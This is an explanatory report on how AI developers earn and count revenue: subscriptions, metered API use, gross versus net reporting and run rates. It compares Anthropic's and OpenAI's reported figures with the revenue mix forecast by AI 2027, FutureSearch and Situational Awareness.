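# Coding agents, business API sales and consumer subscriptions: the AI revenue mix and what short-timeline scenarios predicted

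## How AI companies charge for their models and how the revenue is counted

A short-timeline scenario is a detailed account of a future in which AI matches or passes top human experts within a few years, usually by first automating AI research. Some of these scenarios also describe who pays for the AI along the way, mostly employers who buy agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) to do work that staff did before. The source of revenue, as well as its size, might therefore be evidence about a scenario. A company could earn $24 billion a year from 100 million people who each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, or from firms that hand whole software projects to agents. Only the second would be much of a sign that AI is taking over skilled work, and software is the skilled work closest to AI research. At least one large developer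 seems to be planning on the link between software and AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as AI that improves AI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the most detailed figures. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Investors and unnamed sources gave the press many of the figures for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

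### The ways of selling

The simplest arrangement is an individual subscription, which charges a fixed monthly fee for any amount of use up to the plan's limit. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and two Max plans with larger usage allowances at $100 and $200. Companies can buy the same kind of access for their staff by the seat. With annual billing, a standard Team seat costs $20 per user per month and a premium seat costs $100. Both individual and seat fees count as subscription revenue.

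Developers of other software mostly buy through the API, the interface through which their programs use a model. They pay for the text processed, counted in tokens, which are word fragments somewhat shorter than an average English word. Sacra gives a price for Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about 1.4 cents. An agent working through a large body of code might call the model many times, reading 2 million tokens and writing 100,000 in total. That job costs $10 before any discount for repeated input, about 700 times as much as the question. Agents therefore matter so much to consumption revenue, which is charged by measured use, because they can increase it without any new users signing up.

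Consumption revenue also falls when prices do, unless usage rises enough to make up for it. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, although revenue still grew by 47%.

Many large customers pay both subscription and usage fees. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month and also charges for usage at API rates, so one invoice contains subscription and usage revenue.

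AI companies also sell through cloud providers. A company that already rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude there under its existing purchasing arrangement and pay for it on its cloud bill. The provider collects the money and keeps a share. According to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which is based on a confidential draft of the filing that Reuters obtained, 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Cloud sales have no pricing scheme of their own, so this revenue is already counted in the consumption or subscription figure.

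AI companies can also charge advertisers rather than users. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start showing ads in ChatGPT to some users in the United States, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. Anthropic sells no advertising (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Advertising revenue depends on how many people look at a chatbot and for how long, so even fast growth in it would be weak evidence that agents are doing employees' work.

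### Four ways to divide the same revenue

A company can split its revenue by pricing (consumption or subscription), by buyer (businesses or individuals), by product, or by the kind of work customers do with the model. Each split covers all of the revenue, so categories from different splits overlap. For example, a freelance programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a $200 Max plan is a subscriber, an individual buyer, a Claude Code customer and a customer who uses the model for coding.

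Sacra reports that consumption made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the "enterprise" share at roughly 80%. The two categories are easy to confuse, but they cover different revenue. A bank's flat monthly seats count only as enterprise, while an individual's payments for extra usage beyond a plan's limit count only as consumption. The similarity of the percentages is a coincidence, or at most a sign that the two groups overlap heavily.

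Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. This is coding-product revenue, meaning revenue a company attributes to a named coding product. It excludes revenue from programmers who paste code into the ordinary Claude chatbot and from other companies' coding tools that call Claude through the API. Coding-driven revenue, meaning all revenue from coding work through any product or channel, must be larger. It is also much harder to measure, because invoices for tokens don't show whether they were used for coding or for other work. To estimate it, an AI company must classify its customers or their requests and decide how to count borderline cases, such as a finance team whose agent writes a script to clean up a spreadsheet.

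This last split matters most for the scenarios, but companies more often publish the other three, and they don't all publish the same ones. Adding "enterprise", "API" and "coding" figures together counts some revenue more than once, because a software firm's spending on tokens to write code belongs in all three.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An employer pays a coding-tool company $100 a month for one programmer's seat. The coding-tool company has no model of its own, so it spends $60 of that on model use bought through a cloud provider. The cloud provider keeps $10 and passes $50 to the model developer.

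How the model developer and the cloud provider book the $60 depends on which of them counts as the seller. If the developer is the seller, it reports gross, booking the full $60 as revenue and the cloud provider's $10 as an expense. If the cloud provider is the seller, the developer reports net, booking only the $50 it receives.

| Company | Developer reports gross | Developer reports net |
|---|---|---|
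| Coding-tool company | $100 subscription revenue, $60 cost | $100 subscription revenue, $60 cost |
| Cloud provider | $10 fee revenue | $60 revenue, $50 cost |
| Model developer | $60 consumption revenue, $10 partner expense | $50 consumption revenue |
| Sum of the three revenues | $170 | $210 |
| What the employer paid | $100 | $100 |

The cloud provider's row assumes that its accounting is consistent with the developer's, but in practice two companies can treat the same sale differently. The developer ends up with $50 and the cloud provider with $10 in both columns.

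An analyst who estimates the size of the AI coding market by adding the coding-tool company's revenue to the model developer's gets $160 under gross reporting, although the employer spent only $100. The analyst has counted $60 twice, first as part of the coding-tool company's revenue and again as the model developer's. The analyst can avoid this by counting only what final customers pay, or by subtracting from each company's revenue what it paid to the next company in the chain. The second method leaves $40, $10 and $50, which add up to $100. The error grows with the share of coding work that reaches the developers through tools such as Cursor, whose maker buys models from other companies.

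The two companies also classify the same money differently. The coding-tool company records the $100 as subscription revenue and coding-product revenue. The model developer records the $60 it receives from that as consumption revenue from an API customer. The $60 is still coding-driven, but none of it comes from the developer's own coding products. A model developer's API revenue can therefore rise steeply because of programmers who have never opened an account with that developer.

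### Run rate and recognized revenue

Most revenue figures in AI news are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale the revenue of a recent short period up to a year. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) defines annualized revenue as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026), who collected Anthropic's successive announcements, calls this the typical calculation. Recognized revenue is the amount a company books for a past period under accounting rules.

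Recognized revenue and run rate differ widely for a fast-growing company. Anthropic recognized $4.585 billion for 2025, according to Rijo, but Anthropic (2026) put its run rate at the end of 2025 at approximately $9 billion in an announcement about its computing suppliers. Both figures can be right because revenue grew quickly during the year. Sacra puts revenue for the first nine months at $2.545 billion, which leaves $2.04 billion, or 44% of the year's total, for the last quarter. A run rate of $9 billion means revenue of about $750 million in the final month, compared with an average of $382 million a month over the year.

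The gap between the two measures is a matter of growth. If revenue grows every month by a steady fraction g, the run rate at the end of the year divided by the year's recognized revenue is

12g / [(1 + g)(1 − (1 + g)^−12)].

The ratio of annualized revenue at year-end to revenue for the whole year is about 1 when a company hardly grows. When revenue grows about 16% a month, the ratio is 1.96, which was Anthropic's ratio for 2025. OpenAI's was lower, at about 1.5. Its finance chief gave an annualized figure of a little over $20 billion for 2025, and The Daily Upside cites a CNBC report of $13.1 billion in revenue for the year.

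Later figures suggest that Anthropic's run rates accurately reflected its revenue in the months they covered. In May 2026, the company announced that its run rate had passed $47 billion. Its recognized revenue for April to June, which came out in October, was $11.555 billion, or $46 billion annualized.

A product's share of revenue should be calculated using the same measure and date for the product and the company. Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic's total run rate was between the $9 billion of December and the $30 billion it announced in early April. Claude Code's share was therefore between 8% and 28%. Dividing its run rate by Anthropic's recognized revenue for 2025 would overstate that share at 55%.

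A run rate is a good forecast only if customers keep buying at the same pace. Most of Anthropic's big customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending whenever they like. 龙 found this risk in the draft filing, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts it with the company's fixed commitments to its suppliers. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, while Sacra estimates its run rate a month later at $80 billion. Sacra had to estimate because Anthropic left the October run rate blank in its amended filing, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes. The analyst in the Morningstar interview called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which seems about right for metered use. Spending counts the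 same in a run rate whether it comes from an employer that is trying agents out and could stop next month or from one that dismissed staff, gave their work to agents and would find it hard to stop paying.

### Gross and net reporting

Accounting rules let a company book the full price of a sale made through a partner (gross) if it is the "principal" in the sale, and only its own share (net) if it is the "agent", which here means an intermediary, not an AI agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the answer depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Companies with the same business model can reach different answers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Anthropic regards itself as the principal when it sells through cloud providers, on the ground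 that it sets the price and provides the service, so it reports gross. OpenAI reports net on certain partner sales, including some through Microsoft.

The choice between gross and net reporting makes a modest difference for Anthropic. 龙 writes that Reuters calculated from the draft filing that the company paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents on each dollar of cloud sales. That is just under 8% of the year's revenue, which fits a source's estimate to Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. OpenAI had complained to its investors and staff that gross reporting inflated its rival's revenue by billions. At the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic was heading for in early September 2026, 6–10% is $4 billion to $6.5 billion, so the complaint was accurate, but the accounting explained only a small part of the difference between the companies. OpenAI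 then expected to pass $40 billion, and Anthropic would still have been $19 billion to $21 billion ahead on a net basis.

Later that month OpenAI seemed to have caught up. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Other outlets repeated the figure, but on October 8 Mills (2026) corrected it to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. A source told Reuters, in a report KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, that OpenAI had also given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for September. About two thirds of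 the apparent jump from $40 billion to $70 billion therefore came from a change of accounting method. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year.

The correction to gross reporting added 40% to OpenAI's revenue, while gross reporting adds less than about a tenth to Anthropic's. This is probably because OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share of what customers pay them. In an example with invented shares, customers spend $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners, and OpenAI receives a fifth of it. Net reporting would count $5 billion and gross reporting $25 billion, and the difference equals the missing $20 billion.

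The correction changes the revenue mix as well as the total, because nearly all customers who buy models through a cloud provider are businesses. For example, a company might have $50 billion of net revenue, half from businesses and half from consumers. If restating its partner sales gross adds $20 billion to business revenue, then even with no new customers, the business share rises from 50% to 64%.

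## The revenue mix assumed in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

Two short-timeline scenarios describe revenue in enough detail to compare with company accounts. AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, the company's models far surpass people at every cognitive task by December 2027. In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AI to automate AI research and lead to superintelligence by about the end of the decade. Revenue matters in both scenarios because the computers cost tens and later hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will probably keep paying for them only if sales grow.

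### How OpenBrain makes its money

AI 2027 describes a mid-2025 in which companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order food or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them regularly. The better agents cost hundreds of dollars a month and still bungle tasks, though many companies find some use for them. In early 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which solves well-defined coding problems very quickly but fails at long tasks, so it needs careful management. A version at a tenth of the price follows in late 2026, and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap remote worker better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Startups then target almost every white-collar profession. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for its own AI research, which brings in no direct revenue.

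AI 2027 co-author Romeo Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that the leading company's annual revenue would be $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. He expected the growth to come from agents that attract high-paying subscribers, above all "drop-in remote workers", which an employer could take on much like a new remote colleague, without first redesigning its procedures. As these agents replaced the chatbot as the main business, a growing share of revenue would come from corporate customers.

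The scenario's main text puts 2026 revenue at $35 billion, compared with Dean's $45 billion. The lower number fits better with his estimate of a $50 billion run rate at the end of that year. If revenue triples steadily over the year, that run rate implies about $32 billion in revenue for the year. For a breakdown by product, Dean refers readers to a separate report by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario.

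### FutureSearch's breakdown

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) works backward from a total of $100 billion in annual revenue. The record time for a company to grow to that level had been falling by about 40% per decade, and on that trend OpenAI could get there in 2027. FutureSearch then asked which products could earn that much, and concluded that OpenAI would need a huge new business in agents. The agent figure is therefore the amount OpenAI would need to reach the total, given what FutureSearch thought the other products could earn, and not an independent estimate of demand for agents.

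| Source of revenue | Run rate, early 2025 ($ billion) | Run rate, mid-2027 ($ billion) | Growth | Share of the mid-2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8× | 15% |
| Enterprise | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6× | 18% |
| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125× | 63% |
| Sum of the rows | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3× | 95% |
| Remainder, probably API | about 0.4 | 4.5 | unclear | 5% |
| Total in the text | about 7 | 99 | about 14× | 100% |

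The three rows for 2027 add up to $94.5 billion, but FutureSearch gives a total of $99 billion in the text. The other $4.5 billion is probably from the API, which FutureSearch discusses as a fourth source of revenue but gives no row. The column for early 2025 also has a gap, of about $0.4 billion. That roughly matches OpenAI's API revenue of about $510 million a year in mid-2024, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a forecast from the following month.

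The consumer share of revenue falls from more than half at the start to about a seventh at the end. Agent revenue would have to double about every four months for more than two years to grow 125-fold by mid-2027, while consumer revenue would have to double only about every 14 months.

"Consumer" here means individual ChatGPT plans, and "enterprise" means software that helps employees with their work, such as an office copilot. The agent row covers AI that does all or most of a job with little supervision. FutureSearch names three early OpenAI agents: Operator, which uses a web browser; Deep Research, which writes research reports; and Codex, which writes code. Much of the initial $0.5 billion may have come from ChatGPT Pro, a $200 monthly plan that included Operator and Deep Research. FutureSearch counted at least 125,000 Pro subscribers, who paid about $300 million a year.

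Enterprise software revenue is hard to separate from agent revenue in a company's accounts, because customers who use a product in both ways might be on the same plan. A programmer who checks every change Codex makes is using it as an assistant, while a team that gives it a project and looks only at the result is closer to replacing a colleague.

### Five kinds of agent work

FutureSearch divides the market for agents into five kinds of work. Assistants schedule meetings, manage messages and coordinate activities. Customer service agents answer routine questions and help with technical problems, in an industry that employs millions of people. Knowledge work agents do the work of analysts and consultants, such as gathering data and writing reports. Software engineering agents write, debug and maintain code, and because programmers are expensive, even a small share of this market would bring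 in a lot of money. Research and development agents would do scientific and technical research for customers. They matter most to the scenario because an agent that can do research for a customer could also do AI research for the company that built it.

In its companion forecast, FutureSearch prices assistants lower than other agents because a person still has to oversee an assistant, while the other agents effectively replace workers. An agent that replaces a full-time employee could cost a large fraction of that employee's salary and still save the employer money.

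OpenAI had talked about charging $20,000 a month for an agent that does "PhD-level research". There were also reports of prices of $10,000 a month for software development agents and up to $2,000 for simpler ones. The number of customers needed to generate $62.6 billion a year depends greatly on which of these prices they pay.

| Type of agent | Monthly price | Subscriptions needed for $62.6 billion a year |
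|---|---|---|
| Assistant on the ChatGPT Pro plan | $200 | 26 million |
| Simpler agent | $2,000 | 2.6 million |
| Software development agent | $10,000 | 520,000 |
| Research agent | $20,000 | 260,000 |

To earn $62.6 billion from agents at $200 a month, OpenAI would need more subscribers than the 15.5 million people who paid for any ChatGPT plan in January 2025. At $10,000 a month it would need about half a million, each paying $120,000 a year, which is in the range of a US programmer's salary. FutureSearch also mentions reports that the investment company SoftBank planned to spend $3 billion on agents and other OpenAI products. OpenAI would need 21 customers of that size to reach $62.6 billion. A realistic mix would combine several prices, but without the expensive agents, OpenAI would need a mass market.

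The dates are also a problem, because FutureSearch needs the agent revenue by June 2027 and OpenBrain doesn't release its cheap remote worker until July. Before that, OpenBrain sells Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it, while Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 stay inside the company. So most of the $62.6 billion would have to come from agents that still need careful management, or from improved versions of them. It seems hard to charge anything like a salary for those agents.

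### Why FutureSearch expected little from the API

In Gradient Flow's interview *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said he thought it very implausible that OpenAI's API business would grow to $10 billion. He expected a race to the bottom on price, because Google, Anthropic and the developers of freely downloadable models all sold access to good models, and customers could switch suppliers almost immediately, as his own company had done. He was also sceptical of ChatGPT subscriptions, because free chatbots were already good. He saw agents as the only credible path to much larger revenue.

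The argument depends on what the buyer compares the product with. A software company that needs text processed compares models' prices per token, while an employer that needs a job done might compare an agent with an employee, who costs far more than the computing. But if three companies offer equally good AI programmers, a human programmer's salary is only an upper limit, and competition could push the price most of the way down to the cost of running the model. High agent prices therefore require a seller with no close rival, a position OpenBrain holds in AI 2027 with a lead of three to nine months.

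Falling token prices also don't necessarily reduce API revenue. FutureSearch reports that usage of OpenAI's API rose sevenfold during 2024, from 200 million to 1.4 billion tokens per minute. With that growth, revenue would have risen even if the average price had dropped by 80%. Agents use many tokens, so their spread might increase API revenue as well. In the scenario itself, investors pour billions into startups that build products on other companies' models, and such startups normally buy through the API.

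The breakdown also sorts revenue partly by kind of work and partly by how customers pay, so a coding agent billed by the token could count under either agents or the API. FutureSearch's reasoning applies most clearly to plain API sales, where the customer buys only text processing and builds the rest of the product itself.

### FutureSearch's own forecast

The breakdown shows how OpenAI might earn $100 billion if AI improves as fast as in the scenario. FutureSearch itself expected much less. In May 2025 its median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. The scenario's $99 billion is well above that range, so FutureSearch gave it less than a 10% chance.

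The median forecast has a very different mix. Agents bring in $3.7 billion, or 9% of the total, which is less than the API's $5 billion. About $2.6 billion of the agent revenue comes from 1.1 million people who pay $200 a month for assistants like Deep Research, and the rest comes from early customer service and knowledge work agents. FutureSearch assumed there would be no AI software engineers or researchers by mid-2027. Enterprise products bring in $9 billion, and most of the remainder comes from consumers, with 62 million ChatGPT subscribers.

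Agents account for $58.9 billion of the $60 billion difference between the two projections. Schwarz told Gradient Flow that if OpenAI's revenue fell in between, at $60 billion to $90 billion, at least a third of it would probably come from agents. FutureSearch's forecasters thus agreed with the scenario that very high revenue would require agents, but they doubted that agents good enough to replace people would arrive in time.

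FutureSearch has since raised its median forecast for the mid-2027 total from $42 billion in June 2026 to $66 billion in late August, $92 billion in October and $95 billion in November, with an 80% range of $64 billion to $145 billion (*OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*, 2026). The November median is 4% below the total in the scenario breakdown. It counts partner sales net, as OpenAI reports them, so the equivalent gross figure would be higher.

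A similar total doesn't imply a similar mix, because OpenAI could reach nearly $100 billion by mid-2027 without selling many agents at prices close to a salary. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* (2026) attributes the surge in the third quarter of 2026 to a backlog of enterprise and Codex deployments. It forecasts that agents and workplace adoption will keep growing quickly, and lists advertising, which had no row in the 2025 breakdown, as a possible source of further growth.

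### An objection and the authors' reply

Randaly (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, criticized the revenue projection early on in *Comments on "AI 2027"*. Randaly pointed out that FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying ChatGPT subscribers for April 2025, when the actual number, which OpenAI had given to the press, was 20 million (Palazzolo and Efrati, *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%*). Randaly also noted that the scenario's $140 billion for 2027 was more than OpenAI expected for 2029, and that FutureSearch seemed to assume a near-monopoly in agents like the one OpenAI had in consumer chatbots. Businesses choose suppliers differently from consumers, and OpenAI had no large technical lead. Businesses might also hesitate to let agents act independently if developers couldn't make them behave reliably.

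The subscriber error has little effect on the mix. If the consumer figure for 2027 were too high by the same proportion, correcting it would lower consumer revenue from $14.5 billion to $10.7 billion and raise the share of agents from 63% to 66%. Randaly accepted that most of the growth came from agents, but argued that a model that overestimated growth in the only period anyone could check would probably overestimate it elsewhere. That argument is reasonable but limited, because a few months of chatbot subscriptions are weak evidence about demand for a product that barely existed. The near-monopoly is a more serious problem, because agent prices depend on it.

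Replying to Randaly, Dean wrote that AI 2027 presented its course of events as the most likely one, on the fast side, and not as a median forecast. Given the capabilities in the story, he thought $140 billion might even be too low. He also said that OpenBrain wasn't OpenAI. Its revenue represented roughly the highest of any leading AI developer, including Anthropic, xAI and Google's AI business. He considered the exact breakdown relatively unimportant, as long as the monthly price and number of subscribers could plausibly multiply to about $100 billion. He didn't think this required a monopoly, because OpenBrain's technical lead could give it a large share of the market.

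Randaly answered that large sales to businesses often take longer to close than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. The people who buy business software often don't use it themselves, and they may prefer a familiar supplier to the best product. This seems a strong point about agents sold through large negotiated contracts, but it has less force for metered products, because a customer with an account can multiply its spending without another negotiation.

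Dean's reply defends the scenario's revenue total better than its revenue mix. If OpenBrain is whichever company leads, a reader can compare the scenario with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives the prediction two chances to come true. If only price times subscribers matters, the revenue doesn't have to come from agents. About 83 million people paying $100 a month for software that makes them somewhat faster at their jobs would also bring in $100 billion a year.

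### Aschenbrenner's office add-on

Aschenbrenner had used almost the same example a year earlier. He asked when a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI products and API sales. OpenAI's run rate had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He extended that trend "very naively" to $10 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. The last date is slightly early, because $2 billion in February 2024, doubling every six months, reaches $100 billion only in December 2026.

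Aschenbrenner used Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers, to show that the $100 billion milestone was less far-fetched than it sounded. If a third of those subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year from it. About 24% of them would be enough to reach $100 billion. He thought the price would be easy to justify because the add-on would have to save an average worker only a few hours a month. At $35 an hour, three hours are worth $105.

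This first step is a subscription for employees who keep their jobs and do them a little faster. FutureSearch's scheme would put the add-on in the enterprise row, which supplies $17.4 billion of the $99 billion. Aschenbrenner's example therefore reaches $100 billion entirely through a category that FutureSearch considered much too small to produce that much. The difference comes mostly from the number of customers. A company that already bills 350 million people can add a charge to an existing plan, while OpenAI had to win its business customers one by one. Aschenbrenner also expected this revenue to come from powerful systems that still fell short of human-level AI, so reaching $100 billion this way would be little evidence that AI could replace a skilled worker.

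In Situational Awareness, AI replaces workers at a later stage. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Aschenbrenner argued that a drop-in remote worker able to automate even a fraction of their jobs would pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster. If those wages total $20 trillion, for instance, 5% of them would cover the cluster in a year. His example is a fully automated programmer. The argument holds even if agents work in only a few occupations, as long as they do enough work for which employers now pay high wages.

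In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner considered why AI revenue might come late. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit a chatbot into their procedures, and earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to deliver their full benefits. Agents might spread much faster, because a company could add one to a team like a new colleague. He therefore thought revenue might jump when models could work this way. Randaly's objection about slow sales would still apply, since a company has to decide to buy an agent before using it.

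A revenue mix dominated by subscriptions could fit Aschenbrenner's account of the period before AI remote workers arrive, but in mid-2027 it would contradict FutureSearch's breakdown.

### The claims to test

Four claims about the revenue mix are specific enough to check. The sources don't all make them.

| Claim | FutureSearch's breakdown | AI 2027 and its compute forecast | Situational Awareness |
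|---|---|---|---|
| Agents bring in most of the revenue | Yes, about two thirds by mid-2027 | Yes, but without a percentage | Not needed for the first $100 billion |
| Agents work in many occupations | Yes, in five kinds of work | Yes, in almost every white-collar profession after July 2027 | Possible, but one large occupation might be enough |
| The price of agents depends on wages | Yes, a large fraction of a salary | Only loosely, through "high paying subscribers" | Implied for remote workers |
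| Plain API sales are minor | Yes, probably about 5% | No claim | No claim, and API sales count toward the $100 billion |

FutureSearch makes all four claims, and the two about wages and the API are clearly its own. Large API sales would count against FutureSearch's analysis of competition but would hardly affect the story in AI 2027. The claim that agents bring in most of the revenue is closer to the scenario, because Dean also expected a remote worker service to become the main business.

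Agents could bring in two thirds of a company's revenue with nearly all of that coming from programmers, in which case the claim about agents' share of revenue would be right and the claim about occupations wrong. This would still fit an important part of the scenario, in which the models get good at coding first and OpenBrain uses them to speed up its research. It would fit much less well with FutureSearch's picture of agents taking over customer service, office work and research at about the same time.

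One way to test the claim about wages is to watch an agent's price as models get cheaper to run. If the price is tied to the salary of the person the agent replaces, it should stay about the same, and the seller's margin should grow. If it falls with token prices, competition between AI companies is setting it, and the employer keeps most of the savings. A high bill alone doesn't show that the seller charges by the value of the work, because an agent that processes billions of tokens is expensive at ordinary API prices too.

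FutureSearch's figures are for mid-2027, so late 2026 is too early to expect the full mix. If each row of the table grew at a steady rate from March 2025 to June 2027, then at the end of 2026 agents would bring in about $21 billion, just under half of the revenue in the three rows, and enterprise products and consumers would bring in about $11 billion each. If agents had only a quarter of the revenue at that date, the mix would be well behind the forecast, even if the company's total revenue was ahead of it.

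## Anthropic: four fifths of revenue from metered usage

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay and don't list agents separately, so they are only indirectly comparable with FutureSearch's breakdown. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, $26.3 billion (79%) of that came from consumption and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions.

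Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, with results up to the end of June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on November 2, replaced the half-year accounts with unaudited nine-month accounts, according to Rijo. The US securities regulator declared the registration effective on November 18. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and opened 34% higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The offering closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter.

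### The split since 2025

A note to the accounts gives the same split for earlier periods. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) reports the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*.

| Period | Consumption ($ billion) | Subscription ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.80 | 0.79 | 4.59 | 83% |
| January to June 2026 | 13.06 | 3.22 | 16.29 | 80% |
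| July to September 2026 | about 13.2 | about 3.7 | 16.96 | about 78% |
| January to September 2026 | 26.3 | 6.9 | 33.2 | 79% |

The split for July to September is calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month figures. It is approximate because Sacra rounds to the nearest $0.1 billion.

Metered usage makes up most of Anthropic's revenue in every period, but its share has fallen by about five percentage points since 2025. Subscription revenue in the third quarter was 2.3 times its quarterly average in the first half, while consumption revenue was 2.0 times its average. Anthropic also sells agents for a flat fee, by including Claude Code in its individual plans, so the shift doesn't mean that agents became less important.

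### What each line can contain

Consumption revenue includes API tokens, extra usage on top of a seat or plan, and fees for a newer product, Claude Managed Agents, which runs a customer's agents on Anthropic's own systems. The service costs $0.08 per hour of activity in addition to the tokens, so an agent that worked around the clock for a 30-day month would add $57.60 in hosting fees. These fees are not based on what a person would earn for the same work.

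Subscription revenue combines individual plans and company seats. Both subscription and metered revenue can come from coding or from work unrelated to software.

| Customer | Revenue line | Coding-product revenue? | Coding-driven revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who uses Claude Code on a Max plan | Subscription | Yes | Yes |
| A bank whose engineers use Claude Code at API rates | Consumption | Yes | Yes |
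| The maker of a coding tool, such as Cursor, that buys tokens for its users | Consumption | No | Yes |
| A scientist on a Pro plan who asks the chatbot to fix a script | Subscription | No | Yes, in part |
| A retailer that runs a customer service bot on the API | Consumption | No | No |
| A lawyer who summarizes contracts on a Team seat | Subscription | No | No |

A dollar of subscription revenue can also pay for more coding than a dollar of consumption revenue. For example, if a programmer gave Claude Code one large job every working day, and each job cost $10 at API prices, the total would be about $210 a month. The same work would cost less than half as much on the $100 Max plan, provided it fit within the plan's allowance. The 21% of revenue from subscriptions may therefore understate the share of coding that people do under flat fees.

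Individuals' plans must bring in less than 21% of revenue, since that figure includes company seats, but how much less is unclear. GeekPark found no counts of paying subscribers or of daily or monthly users in the filing. Anthropic books the computing it gives to free users as a sales and marketing expense, which fits its description of how individuals lead to company sales. In its account, a programmer starts using Claude alone and then persuades an employer to adopt it, and the employer ends up paying for metered use. Some of the metered revenue therefore began with someone on a $20 subscription or the free plan. Anthropic warns investors that this route depends on personal use continuing to turn into company use, and that a rival with a stronger consumer business could cut it off.

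Some of the revenue probably has little to do with coding or office work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers breaking its policies or terms of service. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a developer queries a model an enormous number of times to train another model on the answers. Distillation would show up mostly as metered usage, and it might look like demand for agents even though no employer was buying work.

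### Who pays

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier and about 20 at the end of 2023. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the period. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

The average large customer paid $2.2 million and the average small one about $230. The small customers include firms that paid tens of thousands of dollars, so the typical small customer must have paid well under $230. A Pro plan costs $240 for a full year, so many of them probably subscribed for only a few months. Small customers spent $9.2 billion in total, but Anthropic's subscription revenue for the period was at most $7.7 billion, so at least $1.5 billion of their spending was metered.

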